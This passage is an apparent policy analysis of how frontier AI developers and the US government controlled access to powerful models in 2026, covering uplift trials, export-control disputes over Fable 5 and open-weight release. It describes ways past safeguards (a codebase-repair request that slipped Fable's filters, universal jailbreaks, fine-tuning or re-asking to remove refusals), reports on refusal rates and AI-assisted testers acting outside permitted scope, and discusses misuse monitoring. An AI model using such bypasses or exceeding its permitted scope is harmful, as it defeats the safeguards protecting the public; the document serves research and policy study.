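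The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was a strict form of this control. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* lists 11 launch partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and reports that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software had access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and more than 99% of them were still unpatched, so a public release could have helped attackers find them before they were fixed.

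Digital Watch objects that one private company was finding the flaws, coordinating their disclosure and deciding who could use the tool. The partners did not include Anthropic's rival OpenAI. Private control also depends on the company's security, and in March an unsecured data store had exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including a draft announcement of the model.

Anthropic later launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, using the same underlying model for both but lifting some safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Separate programmes give verified security and life-science professionals more permissive versions of some Claude models. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also considers signals that an account is trustworthy, which may spare some users a wrongful block without requiring a formal check.

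OpenAI began with broader access, expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in April 2026 to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with a model that refused fewer security requests, according to TestingCatalog. It was more cautious with Astra, the first of its models it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, was to follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the general release went first to selected organisations and that paying customers were due to get it within days. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

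That same week Anthropic relaxed its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that customers had complained about refusals, and that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions in its updated models and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. It also introduced a way to monitor business customers for misuse without storing their data. These percentages do not show whether the classifiers had become more accurate or Anthropic had accepted more risk. Both companies want to sell to the same people they must decide whether to trust. They were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

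Verification also has practical limits. In June, the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, treating access as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### How much models help beginners in biology

All these checks rest on the assumption that a model's answers give a dangerous person real uplift. The largest public laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found less uplift than many people feared. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants, chosen at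 random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). At growing cells, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial would probably have missed even a substantial effect, because far fewer people finished than the researchers expected. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

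Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift on computer-based tasks. They gave 57 biology novices difficult problems in virology, molecular biology and related subjects, with ample time and either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper says novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also attempted, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

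These results are consistent if answering questions and doing laboratory work are different skills. Hong and colleagues suspect that written tests overestimate what a novice can do at a bench. Their trial used models from mid-2025, though, and they warn against treating it as a worst case. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. If models become good at coaching people through laboratory work as well as answering questions, laboratory skill will be less of a barrier.

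### How much models help attackers

In cybersecurity, the evidence changed within months. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, commissioned a trial from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues asked 157 people to carry out three simulated attacks, and gave half of the people AI to help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) reports the results. Most differences between the two groups were too small to distinguish from chance, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical users. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who did needed at least three more attempts to get an answer, so the safeguards slowed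 people down.

The 2025 trial no longer shows what a novice can do. By June, the same researchers had given the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using publicly available models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). With simple instructions and hardly any human help, Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The simulated targets had no defenders watching for an attack, so a real company would be harder to break into.

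People with some experience benefit too. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, matched 40 people in pairs by their experience of penetration testing, which means authorised attempts to break into a network. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. After eight hours, those with AI averaged 65.95 points and the others 26.75. Of those with AI, 65% reached the internal network, compared with 15% of the others. The best individual score came from someone working without AI. Those with AI also took 505 actions against systems outside the permitted area, compared with 8 by the others. Verifying a defender's identity would not prevent that kind of harm.

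It is less clear who gains most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported on a hacking competition between 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. Experienced teams gained and less skilled ones did worse, the opposite of the RAND trial's tentative finding. The competition was not a controlled trial, so teams that chose to use AI may have differed in other ways.

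### Safeguards under attack

According to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, government testers at the AI Security Institute found a general way past the safeguards of every system they tested. But on requests about biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, a leading model's safeguards took experts about 40 times as much effort to defeat as those of another model released six months earlier. Protection varied greatly between companies and between types of request. The institute adds that even when a model complies, its answers may be wrong or too hard for a novice to follow.

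Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general bypass, according to SecurityWeek. That is encouraging, but a determined government could search for far longer.

Some misuse has got through. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Anthropic rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of that year and 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and Anthropic designed the risk score itself. In the worst case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, the operators of a spying campaign used Claude Code to break into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. The bans show that monitoring catches some misuse,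 but nobody knows how many similar accounts went unnoticed.

### Search engines and models without filters

Critics of these safeguards argue that a refusal achieves nothing if users can find the same content with a search engine. Both biology studies tested this by giving their comparison groups internet access. Search engines were a poor substitute for AI on Zhang and colleagues' problems, except in one task where everyone received the key research paper. The group without AI scored slightly higher on that task, 58% against 53%. Errors in how the researchers set up the task make the comparison less reliable, but it suggests that models help most with finding the right information. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory, people with search engines did about as well as those with AI at completing the core tasks, so filtering the models' answers would probably have prevented very little.

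Models with few safeguards are a more serious problem for filters. Yu and colleagues chose the DeepSeek model partly because it rarely interrupted security work on safety grounds. Its users more than doubled their average score, and no filter on Claude or ChatGPT would have stopped them. However, the AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattack skills in a joint British and American assessment in July 2026. A filter on the strongest models therefore withholds abilities that freely available models still lack.

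Anthropic's rules already aim to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, while letting it find the rest. Anthropic illustrates its proposed scale for rating safeguard failures with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding the flaw that month, when nothing else could, Anthropic would rate the failure as serious. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same failure would score zero.

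## Treating access to a model as an export

AI companies themselves chose the refusals, filters and identity checks on their hosted models. In June 2026 the US government imposed a further limit by requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two Anthropic models. Export licences had previously applied to things that are transferred, such as a chip, a file or a blueprint. People who use a hosted model never receive the model itself, so lawyers immediately asked what Anthropic could have exported.

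### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with filters, to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders. Security researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way round Fable's filters. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

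At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person in the world. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone but left its other models on.

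On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued the US government. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter let "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, but did not change the licence requirement for Fable 5. DW reported that Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and deal with security problems proactively. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

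### Two accounts of the weakness

Anthropic and the government agree that somebody got round Fable's safeguards, but not on how much it mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the problem only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the model found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any special technique.

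*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides showed that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or pull the model.

Anthropic was less dismissive on 30 June, when it acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them produced the same demonstration. Anthropic was testing its own product, and Rasser noted in late July that the technical details of Amazon's claims were still unclear. If the tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. Officials might still have worried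 that a trick that unlocked one routine task would also unlock more dangerous ones, but no tester had found a general bypass.

### Exporting the weights

Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a Commerce rule covering items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review finds his use of the Commerce rule odd because the letter covered all foreigners and named no military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities made the risk real but calls the worldwide reach unprecedented. Both powers also apply only if something counts as an export.

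Model weights are the easiest thing to treat as an export. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only people who can access them on Anthropic's servers, mainly foreign employees. To cover those employees in the United States, the government would have to treat weights as technology rather than as object code, which the deemed export rule exempts. A Biden-era rule listed weights as technology, but the Trump administration abandoned it.

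Rozenshtein points out that such a control could make foreign talent harder to hire and shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further, writing that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American labs from their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. They overstate the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban did not cover.

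### Exporting the answers

The government could instead argue that Anthropic exports something each time Fable answers a foreigner. The Commerce rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item they cover, no matter who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this definition clearly includes AI outputs. It cites tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about weapons on the Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one weapons category. The tests do not show that the answers were accurate, because nobody built anything from them.

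Just Security treats the company that runs the model as the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil penalties do not depend on fault, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model. An opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) seems to point the other way, since it held that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of the data its customers produce. But those customers brought their own data and often their own programs, while Anthropic supplies the model that composes the answer, so the opinion protects it less than it protects an ordinary cloud company.

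A model's answer that repeats a public website should fall under the exclusion for published information. But Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and that a private reply to one customer is not publication.

Hacking tools are the best test of this theory, because they were what worried officials and the Commerce Control List already covers some of them. In 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control items related to *intrusion software*, which is designed to evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections, and then to take or change data or make the machine run outside instructions. The United States proposed its own version in 2015, but security researchers objected that they would need licences to report flaws to foreign software makers. The government did not issue a narrower rule until 2021.

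The resulting entries leave out intrusion software itself. If they included it, a traveller with an infected phone might be an exporter. They cover programs specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software, and technology for developing it. They exempt telling the people responsible for a flaw about it so that they can fix it. Applied to a chatbot's answers, they would probably work like this:

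| What a foreign user receives | Do the intrusion-software entries cover it? |
|---|---|
| Repairs to a contract-drafting program | No |
| A list of flaws in the user's own code, with fixes | Probably not |
| An explanation of a well-known flaw | Probably not, because the information is already public |
| A finished exploit | Often not, because it is intrusion software |
| Instructions for writing an exploit for an unpatched flaw | Probably yes, as technology |

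A chatbot might therefore be free to write an exploit for a foreigner but need a licence to explain how to write one. That distinction suited people who traded surveillance tools, but it makes little sense for a model that can do both in one reply. The entries would also have covered little of what Amazon reportedly found, which was mostly flaws in existing code. They probably do not cover Fable itself either, because a model that writes contracts as well as exploits is hard to call specially designed for generating exploits. A version trained for attacks might qualify.

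The output theory could support requiring a licence for some answers to some foreigners, but the June letter covered every answer to every foreigner. Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not identify any particular outputs or the controlled items they would help to make.

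A narrower rule would be hard to follow. According to Just Security, an expert can take hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled. The answer also depends on the nationality and location of the recipient, who can falsify both.

### Access as a release

Legion's Canadian developers never had the weights, and help with legal software is not controlled technology. The letter could cover them only if using the model was itself an export.

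The deemed export rule applies to a foreigner inside the United States only if there is a *release*. Under BIS regulations, an inspection or exchange is a release only if it gives the foreigner technology or source code. Someone who types a question into Fable sees neither the weights nor the code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS explanation that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

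The rules on object code make the theory look even weaker. A company can usually give a foreigner in the United States a copy of a program's object code without making a deemed export, so it would be strange if letting the same person use a program without a copy were a deemed export. The rules exempt object code even though engineers can reverse-engineer it, which weakens any reply from Commerce that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation.

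Sending object code to someone abroad is an export, so the government would have to show that Anthropic sends something to its foreign users besides answers. The Bureau's own opinions on cloud computing make that difficult:

- In 2009 it decided that providing computing power is a service outside the rules, and that the provider need not ask a customer's nationality.
- In 2011 it decided that foreign staff who maintain a cloud provider's servers do not receive a deemed export by doing so, according to a summary by DeButts (2014).
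- Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned customers who used programs on a server without downloading them. The Bureau found no export of software.

The 2014 opinion added that "there may be export of technology", which leaves room for the argument about outputs. Mayer Brown reports that companies have widely relied on all three opinions, which were still on the Bureau's website in late June 2026.

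A rule added in December 2024 is more helpful to the government. Under it, a software key that lets a customer use a program needs a licence if the program does. If Fable needed a licence, officials could argue that a login to Fable needed one too. But the rule seems to concern customers who already have the software and need a key to unlock it. Applying it to a hosted model would also conflict with the Bureau's view that using software on a server does not export it.

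In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau control foreigners' remote access to items under its rules. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacks this power now. The bill is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes write a law to settle a doubt. But together with three opinions on the same side, it makes the access theory hard to defend, and the June letter depended on that theory.

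Legion argued that the letter "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", including emergency sanctions law. The Treasury already uses that law to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, but the law does not allow the government to restrict "informational materials". Lutnick withdrew the letter a week after Legion sued, and no court appears to have ruled on any of these theories.

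### What users lost and attackers kept

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that Fable 5 was already integral to building and running its platform. The claim is weakened by the fact that Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. The loss to Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to dismiss, because the order was meant to improve security but interrupted an ally's safety tests by cutting off access to the models.

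In the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, argues that the order hurt defenders most. Krikorian reports that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after using the earlier Mythos Preview. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97. Krikorian concedes that the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and repair flaws. Losing access for 18 days to a tool that finds more flaws may therefore have done less damage than the article's title suggests.

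Rivals moved quickly to exploit the shutdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three announcements as responses to the order: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, and one from Japan's Sakana, which advertised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. The marketing may have been a response, but large models take a long time to train, so most of the work must have been done before the order. Chinese open-weight models must also have gained most of their popularity on OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models, before the order. Their share of use there rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026.

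Whether these models filled the gap depends on which ability one counts. If Anthropic's tests are right, the gap never existed for the flaws in Amazon's report, because a small, cheap model and an open-weight one could do the same work. That would mean, in terms of the formula in the first section, that nearly every seeker had a substitute and the order could stop almost nobody.

The strongest hacking abilities were less widely available. Krikorian cites British tests in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, so one American rival was close. Krikorian does not claim that the new Chinese models had caught up, and the joint assessment in July found that even the later Kimi K3 trailed the American leaders. But only vetted partners had Mythos 5, and Fable 5 blocked most hacking requests. The order therefore kept Mythos 5 mainly from defenders.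 The order's protective value depended on someone finding a much broader way past Fable's filters during those 18 days.

The government did gain some things. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company promised officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. If Sacks's account is right, the order produced a repair that a request had not, but if Anthropic's is right, officials could have had the same repair by sending the company the report.

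Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut off access to an American model overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect them to look for alternatives, and note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to keep control. Lifting the order could restore access within a day, but it probably would not restore customers' confidence that access will last.

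### A decision without a review

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Kessler said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve an is-informed letter (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department could therefore impose the restriction more easily than Anthropic could have obtained a licence under it.

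Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House, and testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether the Bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assesses models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts did not share the alarm that led to the letter, at least by the end of the month.

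Members of both parties were unhappy with the Bureau's methods. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, called the enforcement ad hoc, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the Bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

The letter also lacked the safeguards that Mark and Scher recommend for licensing models, such as clear standards and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The law may not require these safeguards if releasing a model is not speech, but they are still sensible, because without them no one, including Anthropic, could tell what would satisfy officials.

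Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency that would spend 30 days reviewing powerful models before their release. If someone reported an urgent danger later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then order a temporary remedy. It would have to publish a written decision within 30 days, which courts could review. The remedies would match the problem, so a narrow bypass might require only a repair and closer monitoring.

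A body that checks one specific claim could plausibly act within 72 hours, especially if it had already tested the model. But CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. Rasser also argues that an agency would be harder for industry to capture than a system in which one company's private report to a cabinet secretary can shut down a competitor. Amazon is an awkward example of a company reporting a competitor, since it had invested in Anthropic, but officials had no public procedure for checking its report.

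The Bureau already has a less drastic option. Mayer Brown suggests it could define the model abilities that concern it and list them temporarily in a holding category for new technologies, so that all developers would face the same rule.

### Review before release

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's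 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. But Kessler warned the House committee that the Bureau could still restrict the spread of a model whose developer refused the voluntary route, and said that companies now understood this. On 26 June, while the controls on Fable were still in force, OpenAI announced that its next model would go first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request and limited this first release to the United States. OpenAI presented the arrangement as short-term. If a company restricts its model because it fears a letter like the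 one Anthropic received, the arrangement starts to resemble the official coercion that the Supreme Court condemned in *NRA v. Vullo*, at least if the First Amendment covers the model.

Officials worked out the voluntary framework in private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were calling the approach "ad-hoc". The White House finished the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director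 wanted access to "all" models but did not identify the companies taking part.

Officials can easily justify keeping the tests secret, because a published list of dangerous tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for the threshold, the deadlines or the number of models officials have rejected.

The review may already be stricter than the order's wording suggests. On 6 December Axios reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" (reposted by the LessWrong user interstice, 2026). Axios described the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as something like a secret regulatory regime. It did not identify the models, the dangers officials had found or the legal basis for rejecting them. The June order lets a developer ignore such a rejection, but the developer would have to consider whether the Commerce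 Department would then send it a letter too.

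## Controlling the release of model weights

When Anthropic repaired Fable 5's safeguards at the end of June 2026, every customer got the repair at once because they were all using the company's servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot update the copies people have already downloaded, and a letter from the Commerce Department cannot make those people delete them. Controls on weights therefore have to work before release to have much effect.

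### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up a host's ability to watch for misuse, improve safeguards, choose users and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute. The developer's filters and logs do not apply to copies that people run themselves.

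Users can also change the model by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training on a small set of new examples. A hospital might do this to teach a model its own record-keeping. Someone else might train the model on a few hundred dangerous questions paired with helpful answers until it stops refusing. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that people can sometimes remove the built-in controls in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose controls had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked.

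Many users would not need to retrain a model. When AISI tested two leading Chinese models on hacking tasks, the models rarely refused, and when one did, asking again was enough to get it to comply. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that one of those models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it.

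### A weight file and a gun file

Nobody can recall a gun file or model weights once they are published, but the two differ in ways that matter for controlling them.

| | Printable gun file | Weights of a leading open model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to create | One designer's time | Millions of dollars in computing, plus research staff |
| Who can produce one | Hobbyists anywhere | A small number of well-funded developers |
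| Hardware needed to use it | A printer costing about $250 | About ten data-centre chips |
| How soon it is outdated | Years | Months |

DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its 2024 model V3 cost about $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, best illustrates the hardware a user needs. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, or learned numbers. Forkast reports that the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, or half a byte per parameter. Downloading them would take a little over three hours on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need ten of them just to hold the weights.

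Most people who want to use such a model will therefore rent computers or pay a company to run it. That gives governments a place to intervene that they never had with home printers. But a government or a well-funded criminal group can buy its own chips, and smaller open models run on ordinary computers.

A model's age matters less than the table suggests, because a model keeps its abilities when newer ones overtake it. Its hacking skill becomes less dangerous if defenders repair the flaws it can find, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software.

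### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since users can train away a refusal, some developers have tried to stop the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data and trained several models from scratch. To test whether the models could still learn this material, they trained them further on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after the original training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that appeared in its prompt, for example through a search tool. The models were also small by current standards, with 6.9 billion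 parameters, about one four-hundredth of Kimi K3's total.

In 2025, Anthropic tried a similar filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge, the filter reduced a model's advantage over random guessing by a third, so most of the knowledge that the test could detect remained.

Moonshot has since tried data removal on a leading open model, as *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes. While training K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, where a model learns by trial and error. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

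It then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the program itself, and had three attempts to make the program run any instructions the attacker chose. The version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the published version on 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that K3 had succeeded on 33.3%.

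The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker with ten suitable flaws would still get about eight working exploits instead of nine, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It also put the model below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which Moonshot scored at 85.7% on the same test. Anyone can download V4.1-Flash, so an attacker who wanted the higher success rate could use it instead.

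The experiment is useful because developers rarely publish a comparison of the same model with and without the data. But it provides little evidence about how well removal could work if a developer started earlier. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro was made by training K3 further, so it kept whatever K3 already knew, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Hacking may also be a harder target than biology. A recipe for growing a virus is specific knowledge that a developer can search for and delete, while finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one. Moonshot also tested the model as published, and someone who retrains it on security exercises might recover much of the difference.

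In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Neither completed the hardest network. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders only.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also retrain the model as an attacker might and test how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this in 2025 with the larger of its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers made the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. Testing a retrained model gives a better idea of the effects of release than testing the version the developer plans to publish.

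### How far open models trail

The danger of publishing a model depends on what people can already get elsewhere, and therefore on how far open models trail closed ones. Researchers usually express this gap as a time lag.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days between the first closed model on sale to reach a score on an index of general ability and the release of open weights that match it. K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until the next strong open release shortens it, so figures taken on release day make open models look closer than they usually are. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

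Mozilla, which favours open models, compares task lengths instead in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). It uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Mozilla estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months, which implies that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. If open models' task lengths kept doubling faster, the lag would shrink.

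*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of which are private, so developers cannot see the questions. Other estimates cover only hacking. AISI gave open models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and then a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then looked for the closed model that had done equally well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, which also publishes a general index.

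| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Four months on average since January 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
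| Mantell and Stewart, October | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The difference between results on public and private tests is a reason for caution about the shorter estimates. Developers can train towards a test they can see, and open developers may do so more, so their public scores probably overstate their models' abilities. AISI found the longer lag, of up to seven months, in simulated attacks that also had no defenders watching the network. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly.

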